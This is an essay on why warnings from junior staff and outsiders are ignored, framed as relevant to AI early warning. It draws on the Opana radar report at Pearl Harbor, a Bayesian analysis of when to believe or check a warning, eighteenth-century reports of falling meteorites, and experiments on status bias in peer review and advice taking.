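# Why odd warnings from outsiders and junior staff are ignored, and what follows for early warning about AI

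## What a peripheral warning is, and the points at which it can fail

A peripheral warning is a report of danger from someone who is outside the organisation that would have to act on it, or who has little rank within it. Historians of intelligence, sociologists and safety engineers have mostly studied such warnings after disasters, when an inquiry found that someone had seen the danger and nobody had acted. The same problem now arises with AI, as users, outside researchers and junior staff report dangerous behaviour by AI systems. One of the best-documented cases is a much older one, a telephone call from a radar station in Hawaii. Official inquiries later questioned the men at both ends of the line under oath.

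### The call from Opana

On the morning of 7 December 1941, two US Army privates, Joseph Lockard and George Elliott, were running a mobile radar set at Opana, near the northern tip of Oahu. Their shift ended at seven, but their truck to breakfast had not come, so they left the set on for Elliott, who was new, to practice. At 7:02 an echo appeared about 136 miles out. Lockard first thought the equipment was faulty because, as he said in the Army Pearl Harbor Board's *Testimony of First Lt. Joseph Lockard*, it was the largest echo he had ever seen. He checked the set, found nothing wrong and decided the echo was a flight of aircraft.

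Elliott wanted to telephone the information centre at Fort Shafter, where plotters marked radar reports on a map. Lockard objected that the exercise was over. According to the Joint Committee on Pearl Harbor Attack's *Testimony of George E. Elliott, Jr*, seven or eight minutes passed before they called. Nobody answered the direct line. On the ordinary line Elliott reached a switchboard operator, Private McDonald, who said nobody was around and he did not know what to do. McDonald then left his switchboard, which Lockard recalled was against regulations, and found First Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, a fighter pilot. Lockard himself told Tyler the direction, distance and apparent size of the flight. Tyler thought for a moment and replied, "Well, don't worry about it."

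Tyler estimated that this was at about 7:20. The echo came from the first wave of 183 Japanese aircraft. The National Park Service's *Opana Mobile Radar Site* gives 7:50 as the start of the attack.

Tyler had reasons for not acting on the warning. In the Roberts Commission's *Testimony of Lieutenant Kermit A. Tyler*, which he gave to the first inquiry within weeks of the attack, he explained that he had seen the plotting board in operation only once before and that nothing on it looked irregular. The Navy usually kept its movements secret, so unexplained aircraft were no surprise. He also suspected that American bombers were flying in from the mainland, because he had heard Hawaiian music on the radio on his drive to work. He later told a Navy inquiry, whose proceedings the Honolulu Star-Advertiser describes, that a friend in the bomber command had said stations played this music all night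 whenever bombers were flying in. A dozen B-17 bombers were in fact approaching, and the Army had asked a local station to broadcast all night as a beacon. Tyler was also not on the lookout for an enemy, because the Army had called off an alert about a week before.

The explanation seems to have grown firmer with time. Weeks after the attack Tyler "suspected" that bombers were coming. In the oral history summarised in the National WWII Museum's *Kermit Tyler*, he was certain of it. A later article from the National WWII Museum puts the echo on almost a direct line from San Francisco. But Elliott gave the bearing as three degrees east of north, and San Francisco lies well to the north-east. Tyler himself told the Roberts Commission that he had thought the planes were off course, and perhaps working out some problem. So he did notice something that did not fit, and he found a harmless account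 of it. (An early report by the Secretary of the Navy, printed by the Joint Committee on Pearl Harbor Attack, gives another reason altogether: the officer supposed that the planes came from the American carrier *Enterprise*.)

An anomalous warning is a report of danger that does not fit the recipient's current beliefs about how the system behaves. Tyler believed that large flights near Oahu were American, and a very large one, off course, on a Sunday morning, did not fit that belief well. The Opana report meets the definition only loosely, because the two privates described something unusual but did not tell him the planes were hostile, which left him to recognize the danger himself. Elliott had argued for calling because an unscheduled report would give the interceptors better practice. Afterwards the two men took their log back to camp to show off how far out they had picked up the target.

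### Three ways of being on the periphery

A peripheral observer has little rank in the organisation that would have to act on the warning, works outside it, or trained in a discipline that the people in charge do not share or do not much value. These conditions often occur together, but not always. Lockard was far below Tyler in rank, but Tyler was the outsider on radar, because Lockard had worked with the equipment since August and Tyler had never seen a radar screen.

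*Special Issue on Close Calls, Near Misses and Early Warnings*, a collection edited by Downer and Power (2010), includes two cases that make the differences between the kinds clearer. Harold Shipman was an English family doctor who murdered more than 200 of his patients. A taxi driver had noticed how many of those patients died, and an undertaker had noticed that they often died fully dressed, with no sign of serious illness. Neither worked in medicine or belonged to any body that could discipline a doctor. But an undertaker handles the deaths of many doctors' patients, and so can compare them in a way that is hard for someone working in a single surgery.

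The other case is the BP oil refinery at Texas City, where an explosion killed 15 people in 2005. The refinery employed a manager for process safety, which means preventing fuel leaks, fires and explosions rather than slips and falls. He was an insider and an expert, and had co-written an article on an earlier BP accident. But he did not report to the head of the site, and he asked without success for process safety to be represented on the management team. His superiors judged safety by injury statistics, which explosions barely affect because they are rare.

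The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A hotline for employees would not have helped the undertaker, and protection from punishment would have done little to help the man at Texas City, who had already spoken up.

### Five stages

For a warning to prevent anything, five things have to happen:

1. Someone notices that something is wrong.
2. That person reports it.
3. The report reaches someone able to act.
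4. The recipient believes it enough to check it.
5. Someone acts on what the check turns up.

Ulku Oktem, Rafael Wong and Cigdem Oktem, in the collection edited by Downer and Power, divide the process more finely, into eight steps that run from recognising an incident to closing the last open action. They wrote the list for companies with near-miss reporting programmes, and say that all eight steps must work. The list goes straight from disclosure to prioritising, with no separate step for believing the report. That may be reasonable inside a programme that expects such reports, but when a stranger telephones with an odd story, much of the difficulty is in getting anyone to believe it.

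Modest losses at each stage compound. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five stages lets through 80% of sound warnings, independently of the others. Then only about a third of sound warnings (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) lead to action.

The two men at Opana noticed the echo because a truck was late. They reported it because Elliott kept arguing and a switchboard operator went looking for an officer. Either stage could easily have failed, and then nobody would have heard of Opana.

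It is harder to settle whether the report reached someone able to act. Tyler, the only officer in the building, could have passed it upwards, but probably could have done little more. He told the Roberts Commission that he had very little idea of his duties. Kenneth Bergquist, the operations officer, had put him on the roster. In the Army Pearl Harbor Board's *Testimony of Colonel Kenneth P. Bergquist*, Bergquist counted only three people with enough training to run the control room, including himself, and he was in bed when the attack began. Nobody had ordered him to staff the centre at that hour, but he saw no reason to run the radar and then do nothing with the information. He could not recall telling his trainees to call him if anything came up, though he had it "in the back of my mind" that they should. Tyler was unwilling to wake his commander at 7:15 on a Sunday.

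The warning failed at the fourth stage. Tyler accepted that there were a lot of aircraft but did not find out whose they were, and the centre was badly equipped for this. Officers from the Navy and the bomber command should have been in the room to identify their own planes. Bergquist and his colleagues had pressed for them at a conference on 24 November, but none had arrived by 7 December. Tyler could still have checked by telephoning round the island, though this would have been a nuisance early on a Sunday.

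A check would probably have had limited effect. Only about half an hour remained, and the historian Thurston Clarke, quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, wrote that the Army's fighters needed four hours to arm and take off. But the radar track also showed where the Japanese had come from, and so roughly where their carriers were. According to *At Dawn We Slept*, a history of the attack cited in the same newspaper, nobody in the Army unit told the Navy about the track that day, while the Navy searched in the wrong places. By then everyone knew that the planes had been Japanese, so disbelief cannot explain why the information never reached the Navy.

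### Signal and noise

The Opana report was one of a great many pieces of evidence. Roberta Wohlstetter, an American defence analyst, examined the rest in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), and her account has shaped thinking about surprise ever since. She borrowed the terms "signal" and "noise" from communications engineering. A signal is a piece of evidence that points to a particular danger, and noise is the irrelevant or misleading information that arrives with it.

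Wohlstetter's central claim was that the United States had the relevant materials and failed to foresee the attack "because of a plethora of irrelevant ones" (quoted in Zarate and Sokolski 2009, *Nuclear Heuristics*). According to The New York Sun's *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94, Defense Analyst*, policymakers did expect a Japanese attack somewhere, and Alaska, the Philippines and Malaysia were all candidates. The History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* adds Siberia and the Panama Canal, and notes that earlier indications of an attack had come to nothing and lowered the country's guard. Wohlstetter also insisted that the signals were poor when they arrived. Some were ambiguous, and some were even evidence against an attack on Hawaii. They look clear now because we know what happened, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias.

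This fits Opana only partly. On other mornings Lockard had tracked many harmless echoes, from patrols, a commercial airliner and practice flights. But 7 December was, in his words, "a rather dull morning", and nothing obscured the echo. The person on duty can lack information even when the organisation as a whole has too much. Tyler did not know where the American planes were, though other people in the services did.

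Thomas Schelling, the economist who wrote the foreword to Wohlstetter's book, saw causes of surprise unrelated to noise. His list, reproduced in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), includes dangers that everyone assumes somebody else is handling, and people's inability to respond to a crisis until they are sure it is one. Bergquist's unspoken instruction resembles the first cause, and Tyler's moment of thought resembles the second.

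### Misses, false alarms and base rates

A miss is a real danger that nobody acts on, and a false alarm is action on a danger that was not there. If the quality of evidence stays the same, a recipient who acts more readily will have fewer misses and more false alarms. One study of English hospital consultants shows this trade-off. Statistics drawn from hospital records marked Rodney Ledward, a surgeon who harmed many of his patients, as an outlier in three years out of five. They also marked eight other consultants in a sample of 143, and the researchers warned that an outlier is not necessarily a bad doctor. Investigating all nine might have avoided one miss but caused as many as eight false alarms. Mary Dixon-Woods and her co-authors point out, in the collection edited by Downer and Power, that each false alarm is likely to be shattering for the person under suspicion.

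How bad that bargain is depends largely on the base rate, which is how often reports of a given kind turn out to be true. For large echoes north of Oahu, the base rate of enemy attack was, as far as Tyler could know, zero. That was a fair but weak reason for doubt. The Army had used these radar sets for only four or five months, all in peacetime, so their record was little guide to the first morning of a war. A low probability also does not settle what to do. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, reworked the Pearl Harbor evidence with Bayesian methods, which revise a probability as each new piece of evidence comes in. They found relatively low probabilities for the various possible attacks, but thought the consequences were grave enough that the calculation could still have been valuable to decision-makers.

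### Whose failure?

The inquiries disagreed about Tyler. The Army's board held that by "his assumption of authority" he had taken responsibility, and that he should bear the consequences, as Time's *Pearl Harbor Report* recorded. The Navy's court found that the warning system itself had been ineffective, partly because it had no means of telling friendly planes from enemy ones. (The museum's article has every board clearing him, which is hard to square with the Army board's words.)

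That disagreement comes from a question that applies to every unheeded warning, which is how much of the failure was due to the evidence, the observer's standing and the organisation. The evidence may have been too thin or ambiguous to move a sensible person. The observer may have had too little standing, so that the same words from a colonel would have been received differently. The organisation may have had nobody whose job was to listen, or no way to check the warning.

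At Opana the evidence was ambiguous and the organisation was barely working. The warners' low standing is the hardest of the three problems to find, although people often tell the story as one of an officer brushing privates aside. Nothing in Tyler's testimony suggests that he doubted the report because of who made it. Rank does show up in Tyler's reluctance to wake a superior and in Lockard's remark that he and Elliott had argued only as far as they "thought was reasonably safe".

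## When disbelief is reasonable, and why checking needs less than belief

Kermit Tyler weighed the report from Opana against everything else he knew about aircraft near Oahu, and trusted what he already knew. People often treat surprising stories this way, and they are usually right to. The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the classic defence of this habit in *Of Miracles* (1748). He argued that we believe witnesses because experience has taught us that they are mostly right. But experience has also taught us what sorts of things happen, so when someone reports an event unlike anything we have known, we have to ask which would be stranger: that the event happened, or that the witness is lying or mistaken. Hume thought a miracle was nearly always the stranger of the two, because "the knavery and folly of men are such common phenomena". The American sociologist Ron Westrum, in *Science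 and Social Intelligence about Anomalies* (1978), thought that many scientists, past and present, would agree with Hume about any report of something that does not fit accepted models.

This kind of reasoning can be sound and still give the wrong answer. Hume's example was an Indian prince who refused to believe the first accounts he heard of frost. Hume thought the prince reasoned well, even though the accounts were true.

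Richard Price, the minister who published Thomas Bayes's work on probability after Bayes's death, thought Hume should also have considered how easily a particular false report could arise. When a newspaper prints the winning number in a lottery, we believe it, even if the paper is often careless and the odds against that number were enormous. A careless paper could print any of thousands of wrong numbers, so it is very unlikely to print this one by mistake. The rarity of an event therefore does not settle whether to believe a report of it.

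### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule combines the two considerations. In its odds form it is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of the danger before anyone reports it, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report is if the danger is real than if it is not.

Suppose a danger is present in 1 of every 1,000 situations, so the prior odds are 1 to 999. A reporter speaks up in 80% of the situations where the danger is real and in 2% of those where it is not. The likelihood ratio is 0.80 / 0.02 = 40, so the posterior odds are 40 to 999, and a warning has about a 3.9% chance of being correct.

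The result surprises most people, but counting cases makes it easier to accept. Of 100,000 situations, 100 contain the danger, and the reporter gives true warnings in 80 of them. The reporter also gives false warnings in 2% of the 99,900 harmless situations, which adds 1,998. Only 80 of the 2,078 warnings are therefore true.

This is a good reporter by most standards. Yet a recipient who assumes that any one of these warnings is false will be right 96 times in 100, without being arrogant or unwilling to hear bad news. For one warning to make the danger as likely as not, the reporter would have to raise a false alarm in only about 1 harmless case in 1,250. (A second warning of the same quality as the first would raise the probability of danger from 4% to about 62%, but only if the two were independent.) Still, even one warning makes the danger almost 40 times as probable as it was before.

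The prior is often the least reliable number in the calculation, especially for a new kind of system with no track record. Setting it to exactly zero is worse, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero, so no report could persuade someone who starts by calling the danger impossible.

### When nobody knows how good the reporter is

Recipients seldom know how often a stranger raises true and false alarms, and they often judge the stranger by the story. Westrum borrows an example from Sigmund Freud. If someone tells us the centre of the earth is full of carbonic acid, we may doubt it but would consider a test, whereas if they say it is full of jam, we ask what sort of person would think so.

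Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann modelled this reaction mathematically in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). In their model, the recipient is unsure about both the claim and the reliability of the source, and updates both together. A reliable source reports the truth, while an unreliable one reports at random, whatever the truth is. The philosopher Erik Olsson has used a richer version in computer simulations, where each person considers a range of possible reliabilities for a source, including worse than chance. In experiments published in 2018, the psychologist Ulrike Hahn, with Olsson and other colleagues, found that people thought less of a source after it made an unexpected claim, and gave less weight to claims from sources they thought less of.

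Take a danger with a prior probability of 0.001, and a reporter who has a 50% chance of being fully reliable. If the reporter is not reliable, there is a 10% chance of an alarm at random, whether or not there is any danger. In 100,000 such situations the alarms would fall like this:

| Reporter | Danger | Situations | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Real | 50 | 50 |
| Reliable | Absent | 49,950 | 0 |
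| Unreliable | Real | 50 | 5 |
| Unreliable | Absent | 49,950 | 4,995 |

Reliable reporters raise only 50 of the 5,050 alarms, so hearing an alarm should lower the recipient's trust in the reporter from 50% to about 1%. But 55 of the alarms are true, so the same alarm should raise the recipient's belief in the danger from 0.1% to about 1.1%, an elevenfold increase.

In this model, a warning lowers trust in the person who gives it when the danger is less probable than a random alarm, and raises trust when the danger is more probable. So anyone who reports a very rare danger will look unreliable at first, even if they are right.

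A recipient can easily make the mistake of counting the strangeness of the claim twice, and would probably feel sensibly cautious while doing it. Suppose the recipient hears the alarm, lowers their estimate of the reporter's reliability to 1%, and then weighs the same alarm as if it had come from a source already known to be that unreliable. The likelihood ratio shrinks from 11 to 1.1, and belief in the danger stays at about 0.11%, a tenth of what it should be.

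A report's details can completely change the result, as Price's lottery suggests. Suppose the alarm names a particular fault with a prior of 0.001, and an unreliable reporter would name that fault at random only once in 1,000 times. Then an alarm makes the danger about 50% likely, and trust in the reporter stays at 50%.

The model is crude, since no real reporter is perfect and people who raise false alarms usually have some cause for them. But it shows why the recipient's first impression of a reporter should not be final. If someone investigates the alarm in the table and finds the danger, trust in the reporter rises from 1% to 91%, because 50 of the 55 true alarms come from reliable reporters. Without that check, trust stays at 1%, and the recipient will give almost no weight to the same person's next warning on a different matter.

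### Believing, checking and acting

A recipient can check a warning without believing it. Believing a warning means thinking it is probably true, checking it means spending a limited amount of time or money to find out more, and acting on it means taking protective measures, such as shutting a system down. Tyler could have phoned around the island while still thinking the planes were American, and a call would have taken far less effort than sending up fighters.

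A simple rule covers the decision to check. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, and L the loss that timely action would avert, after subtracting the cost of the action. Let s be the chance that the check succeeds, which means that it would find a real danger early enough to do something about it. Let c be the cost of the check. Without a check, the recipient does nothing and saves nothing. With one, the recipient certainly pays c, and saves L with probability p × s. The check is worth making when

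p × L × s > c

Suppose the warning that had a 3.9% chance of being true concerns a danger that would cause $10 million of damage, and a $1 million shutdown would prevent it, so L is $9 million. An engineer could spend a week investigating, at a cost of $5,000, with an even chance of finding the fault if it exists. The check is worth 0.0385 × $9 million × 0.5, or about $173,000, which is about 35 times its cost. An immediate shutdown would not be worthwhile, because it would cost $1 million to avert an expected loss of $385,000. The recipient should disbelieve the warning and leave the system running, but still send the engineer.

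Before the warning, when the probability was 0.1%, the same check was worth $4,500, slightly less than its cost. The warning has made the check well worth doing, although the danger is still very unlikely. Even the alarm in the table, from a reporter whom the recipient now trusts only 1%, would make the check worth about $49,000.

A check that finds nothing makes the danger less likely but does not rule it out. If the engineer had an even chance of finding the fault and missed it, the probability falls from 3.9% to about 2%, still twenty times what it was at the start.

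### Objections to the rule

The rule multiplies a probability by a loss, so a large enough loss can justify checking almost anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging. In Nick Bostrom's version (2009), an unarmed mugger talks Pascal into handing over his wallet by promising an astronomical reward. Under the rule, someone who predicts the end of the world could similarly demand a check, however silly the prediction.

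One reply is that people making false reports can easily claim as large a loss as they like, so p should fall as the claimed loss grows. Another is that s is close to zero for a threat nobody could verify. These replies deal with most of the absurd cases, but philosophers have no agreed method for the rest. A recipient could ignore every probability below some minimum, but would then ignore a few real catastrophes. It seems better to cap L at the largest loss the recipient could realistically prevent, though setting the cap also takes judgement.

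A shortage of staff is a more ordinary problem. Michael Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher whose argument Westrum summarises, thought it might be better to ignore anomalous experimental results than to refute them carefully. He argued that many come from errors that are very hard to find, and that scientists have more useful things to do than look for them. If that holds for trained experimenters' results, it holds even more for the public's uncontrolled experiences.

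I take Polanyi's point to be about c.

A check displaces whatever else the same people would have done with the time. When there are more reports than a recipient has time to check, they can rank them by p × L × s / c and work down the list until time runs out, which leaves some worthwhile checks undone. Polanyi's argument is strong against checks that take months but much weaker against a phone call or a letter asking to see the evidence.

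The last objection is that people invent the numbers. A manager who does not want to look can choose a small L, and an enthusiast can choose a large one. It helps to work out the break-even probability, above which the check is worth doing. In the example it is about 0.11%, so the manager only has to decide whether the danger is more or less likely than that. The loss the check averts could also be thirty times smaller without changing the answer. If the answer changes within the range of honest guesses, the rule cannot settle whether to check, and presenting its output as decisive would be misleading.

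### Stones from the sky

For most of the eighteenth century, scholars dismissed villagers' reports that stones had fallen from the sky. They had good reasons to think such falls unlikely, although writers often tell this as a story of scientific arrogance. As Westrum describes, people in many countries treasured "lightning-stones", which they thought came down with the lightning. When scholars examined these, most proved to be fossils or prehistoric tools. A third kind, with a black crust, was harder to explain and included some real meteorites.

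Ursula Marvin (2007), in *Ernst Florens Friedrich Chladni (1756–1827) and the origins of modern meteorite research*, adds that the old accounts of falling stones were mixed with accounts of rains of blood, milk and wool. Aristotle and Newton had also held that there were no small bodies in space beyond the Moon, so a scholar who followed the best science of the time had no obvious source for the stones.

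The reports were also hard to check. Thousands of people could see a fireball, and nobody doubted that fireballs existed, but only a few people, usually in the countryside, saw a stone land. Scientists could not reproduce a fall, and Westrum points out that the stones were their only independent evidence.

Some savants checked reports of falling stones without believing them. In 1755 five shepherds in Calabria saw a stone fall, and the Prince of Tarsia told his friend Domenico Tata, an abbé in Naples. By his own account, which Westrum quotes, Tata could hardly keep from laughing. But he asked for the stone and a report from the eyewitnesses, which took little effort. The stone came with a formal affidavit and impressed him. He published nothing about it for 39 years, because friends warned him that other savants would ridicule him.

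The French Academy of Sciences also checked a report of a falling stone. In 1768 harvesters at Lucé saw a stone plunge into a field and found it too hot to pick up. The Academy gave a piece to three chemists, including the young Antoine Lavoisier, who measured its iron, sulphur and "vitrifiable earth". They concluded that it was ordinary pyrite-rich sandstone and that lightning had struck it where it lay. A second stone, from Normandy, was similar, so they inferred that lightning tended to strike rocks containing pyrite. A third stone, from Artois, was almost identical.

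Westrum calls the examination cursory. Marvin is kinder, noting that this was the first analysis of such a stone by essentially modern methods and that the Academy published a note inviting physicists to send in anything new. Both judgements seem fair. The chemists analysed the stone in bulk, so they missed the nickel in its metal grains, which later proved to be the decisive clue. In the rule's terms, s was low, so a negative result should have changed few minds. But Westrum found that many people took it as the verdict of science.

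The Barbotan case is harder to excuse. In July 1790 a fireball crossed southern France and stones fell near the village. Jean Saint-Amans, a naturalist, demanded an official testimonial, expecting nobody to produce one. He received a notarised statement that at least 300 citizens had witnessed the fall, along with a stone. He took the statement as further proof that country people were credulous, and his friend Pierre Bertholon, a journal editor, called the event "physically impossible". Calling it impossible amounts to giving it a prior probability of zero, which even 300 witnesses could not raise. Saint-Amans forgot about the stone for more than a decade.

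The German physicist Ernst Chladni, who had trained as a lawyer, took the testimony more seriously. In 1793 he spent three weeks in the library at Göttingen collecting reports of fireballs and of 18 falls. The witnesses lived centuries and countries apart, but their accounts were so similar that he thought they must be telling the truth. This is Price's argument again, since independent mistakes or lies should not agree in their odd details. The argument is weaker if the witnesses had heard the same folk tales, as many savants thought they had.

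Better chemistry made the question easier to settle. In 1802 Edward Howard, an English chemist, and Jacques-Louis de Bournon, a mineralogist, published analyses of four stones that people said had fallen in Italy, England, Bohemia and India. They separated the parts of each stone before testing them. All four stones had nickel in their metal grains, resembled one another closely and differed from any known rock. The naturalist Eugène Patrin objected that Howard's results did not match those of the French academicians, whose check thirty years earlier had been much weaker, but he gave way within months. Saint-Amans read about the new work, ran to his cabinet and found that his own stone matched the description.

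On 26 April 1803 nearly 3,000 stones fell around L'Aigle in Normandy, and the minister of the interior sent the young physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot to investigate. Biot took an indirect route and asked people along the way what they had heard and seen, and from which direction. He mapped the area where stones had landed, an ellipse about 10 kilometres by 4. He also looked for other explanations by comparing the stones with what the local mines and foundries produced, according to Smithsonian Magazine. He found nothing like them there, although they did resemble a stone from Barbotan. Westrum notes that Biot had already come out in favour of meteorites, so he was not a neutral investigator. But he gave doubters a map, physical evidence and testimony that they could examine.

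His report ended most of the remaining opposition, though historians dispute how much credit it deserves. Marvin cites Derek Sears, who thinks Howard's paper did more than anything else to win acceptance, and Matthieu Gounelle, who argues that Biot's account persuaded the French. The popular version, in which scholars scoffed until Biot went to look, omits the chemists' role.

Another doubtful part of the legend is that Thomas Jefferson said he would sooner believe that two Yankee professors would lie than that stones would fall from heaven. NZ Skeptics' *Who believed stones fall from the sky?* (2007) traces the story to a 1933 book that gave no early source. Marvin found a similar remark in an 1884 speech, long after Jefferson's death, and thinks someone added the professors later. In 1808, when a man offered to show him a stone from a fall in Connecticut, Jefferson replied that "we certainly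 are not to deny what we cannot account for". He doubted the man's story but suggested that a scientific society examine the stone.

Westrum criticizes the savants but still calls their presumption against falling stones "a very reasonable one". The same habits of mind served them well in the dispute over animal magnetism, the invisible force with which Franz Mesmer said he could heal people. *Late Enlightenment Crises of Facts*, a historical study, examines this dispute alongside the one over meteorites. The disbelievers tested Mesmer's force through a royal commission in 1784, with Lavoisier as a member, and correctly put its effects down to imagination.

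The savants' mistake was to treat a low probability as a reason not to look. Westrum found that they made very few inquiries on the spot before 1803, though a visit would have taken little effort compared with the value of the discovery. No lives depended on the answer, so the case is a poor guide to how people behave when L is a disaster. Lacroix, a contemporary, came close to separating belief from checking. In a passage that Westrum quotes, he argued that once we can think of a possible cause for a reported event, we should replace denial with doubt and try every means of confirming it. For most savants, the possible cause came from Pierre-Simon Laplace and Biot, who suggested that volcanoes on the Moon had thrown out the stones. The idea was wrong, but it made the reports seem worth investigating.

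## How rank and standing affect who is believed

Jean Saint-Amans dismissed 300 villagers who said that stones had fallen from the sky, and twelve years later he believed a chemist and a mineralogist who said the same. The two experts had higher standing than the villagers, but they also had a new chemical analysis, so the case doesn't show how much of his change of mind was due to standing. Most historical cases have this problem. Measuring the effect of standing requires keeping the content of a report fixed and changing only its source.

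### The status discount

The status discount is the credibility a report loses because of the reporter's standing rather than the evidence. A reporter's track record counts as evidence, so a recipient can trust one reporter more than another without applying a status discount.

Suppose an engineer's alarms have a likelihood ratio of 40, like the reporter's warnings in the earlier example. A tenant raises the alarm in 60% of cases where a danger is real and in 6% where it is not, a ratio of 10. These records justify giving the engineer's alarm four times the weight of the tenant's. If the recipient treats the tenant's alarm as only doubling the odds of danger, it carries a twentieth of the weight of the engineer's. The difference in reliability accounts for a factor of four, and the remaining factor of five is the status discount.

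If the danger had a prior probability of 0.1%, the tenant's alarm should raise it to about 1%, but a recipient who applies the discount raises it only to 0.2%. Even 0.2% is above the break-even probability of 0.11% for the $5,000 check in the earlier example, so a recipient who also skips the check makes a second mistake.

To test whether people discount a claim because of who made it, researchers can present the same content under different names and compare how people judge it. If the judgments differ, the difference may still be justified, depending on how much people could reasonably infer from the name. A mathematical proof should be judged on its steps, whoever wrote it. But if someone reports smelling gas and the smell has gone, that person's reliability is most of the available evidence.

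In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker described a narrower and more serious wrong, which she calls testimonial injustice. It occurs when a hearer gives a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves because of a prejudice about the speaker's social identity, such as race, sex or class. An honest mistake about someone's reliability does not qualify, because a prejudice in Fricker's sense resists contrary evidence. In her central cases, the same prejudice also affects the person in other parts of life, such as work and the courts. Her main example is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury will not believe a black defendant. An officer who doubts a private only because of his rank applies a status discount, but probably does not commit testimonial injustice.

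### One paper under three names

The clearest measurement of how an author's name affects judgments of their work comes from academic publishing. Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics in 2002, wrote a finance paper with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. Smith had about 54,000 citations and Inoua had 42. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which a journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the finance paper. Some saw only Smith's name, some only Inoua's and some no name. Nobody had posted the paper online, so reviewers could not look up who had written it.

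The reviewers sent back 534 reports. The cleanest comparison uses the 313 from people who agreed to review the paper before seeing any author's name, since the name could not have influenced who took part.

| Name on the paper | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 23% | 59% |

Compared with showing no name, showing Smith's name roughly tripled the odds that a reviewer would let the paper through, and showing Inoua's roughly halved them. Smith's eminence therefore accounted for more of the gap than Inoua's obscurity did. Reviewers who saw Smith's name were also more inclined to agree that the data supported the conclusions, although the data were the same.

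The experiment used one paper and one pair of authors, whose names may have suggested different national backgrounds as well as different degrees of fame. When the invitation already named Inoua, the people who accepted were milder reviewers, and the penalty compared with full anonymity was no longer statistically significant. We also can't tell from the experiment which reviewers were right, because no one knows how good the paper really was. A reviewer could argue that a laureate's name is evidence of things a reader can't check, such as how carefully the authors handled their data. That might justify some gap, but it is hard to see how it justifies a more than sixfold difference in the odds when reviewers could read the whole argument.

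### Is it bias or information?

Reviewers at real conferences see a less extreme range of names. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, ran an experiment on 500 submissions to a computer science conference. They randomly assigned reviewers to see authors' names and affiliations (single-blind review) or not (double-blind), and aimed to give each paper two reviewers of each kind. They used the double-blind scores to measure each paper's quality. Among papers of equal measured quality, having a famous author multiplied the odds of a favourable single-blind review by 1.63, an affiliation with a top university by 1.58, and an affiliation with a top company by 2.10.

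These multipliers may partly reflect real differences in quality. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019), in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, point out that papers from top universities may well be better on average. Two double-blind reviewers are a noisy measure of quality, and at this conference their scores correlated at only about 0.38. If their scores miss some of the real difference between papers, that difference can show up in the statistical test as an effect of the university's name. In simulations with no bias, a test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time could find bias half the time or more. Stelmakh and colleagues argue only that the method could not reliably show whether the conference's reviewers were biased.

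Tomkins and colleagues recount an older experiment in which Peters and Ceci resubmitted twelve published papers to the same journals under invented names from obscure, invented institutions. Editors or reviewers spotted three of the resubmissions. The journals rejected eight of the other nine, often citing serious flaws in method. But the experiment had no comparison group of papers resubmitted under their original names, and some of those would surely have been rejected too. When a large machine-learning conference put some submissions through two parallel reviews, the results implied that a second committee would have accepted only 38% to 64% of the papers the first accepted.

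Later experiments disagree about how much standing matters. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts that differed in the author's country and university, and found only weak effects. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, a field experiment by Tim Pleskac and colleagues on 530 conference submissions, found that reviewers who saw the authors' names favoured papers with more senior co-authors. I would be overconfident if I generalised from the laureate alone, because a Nobel prize is an unusually strong signal and an ordinary difference between universities may have much less effect.

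Reviewing a paper also differs from receiving a warning, because a reviewer has the complete paper and weeks to read it, whereas the recipient of a warning usually has to decide whether to look into something that is mostly out of sight. The nearest equivalent in Huber and colleagues' experiment is the invitation, when researchers decided whether to read the paper at all. Of those who replied, 38.5% accepted when they saw Smith's name, 30.7% when they saw no name and 28.5% when they saw Inoua's. The famous name drew more acceptances, but the unknown one seems to have deterred few researchers, since the last two figures are too close to tell apart statistically.

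### When the listener has the power

The recipient's standing may matter as much as the reporter's. In *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2012), 107 students guessed people's weights from photographs. Some then wrote about a time when they had power over someone, some about a time when someone had power over them, and the rest about a trip to the supermarket. They all then saw another person's estimates, which were within 5% of the truth, and guessed again. The students who had recalled having power ignored the advice completely in 66% of their judgements, compared with 34% in the supermarket group and 26% among those who had recalled being powerless.

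A later experiment in the same paper, with 199 participants, varied the adviser's track record. Participants who had recalled being powerless ignored an adviser from the top 5% of performers only 7% of the time and an average one 31% of the time, which is a reasonable use of a track record. Those who had recalled having power ignored the top performer 56% of the time and the average one 53%, so the adviser's standing made little difference to them. According to the paper, an expert's advice felt like a challenge, which made powerful people competitive and more confident in their own guesses.

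There is serious doubt about these data. In May 2025 Harvard revoked the tenure of one author, Francesca Gino (GBH News, *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties*, 2025), after allegations of research fraud, which she denies. This paper was not among the four papers at the centre of those allegations. But Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators record where the data in their joint papers came from, lists Gino as the source of the data for all four studies in this paper.

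Research done without Gino also supports the general finding that people with more power take less advice. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, a 2011 paper by See, Morrison and colleagues, reports four studies that all found this. In one, 208 professionals rated their own power and their co-workers rated how well they took advice. In another, the more powerful participants also ended up with less accurate answers. The more striking result, that powerful people ignore experts as readily as they ignore novices, rests mainly on the data in doubt.

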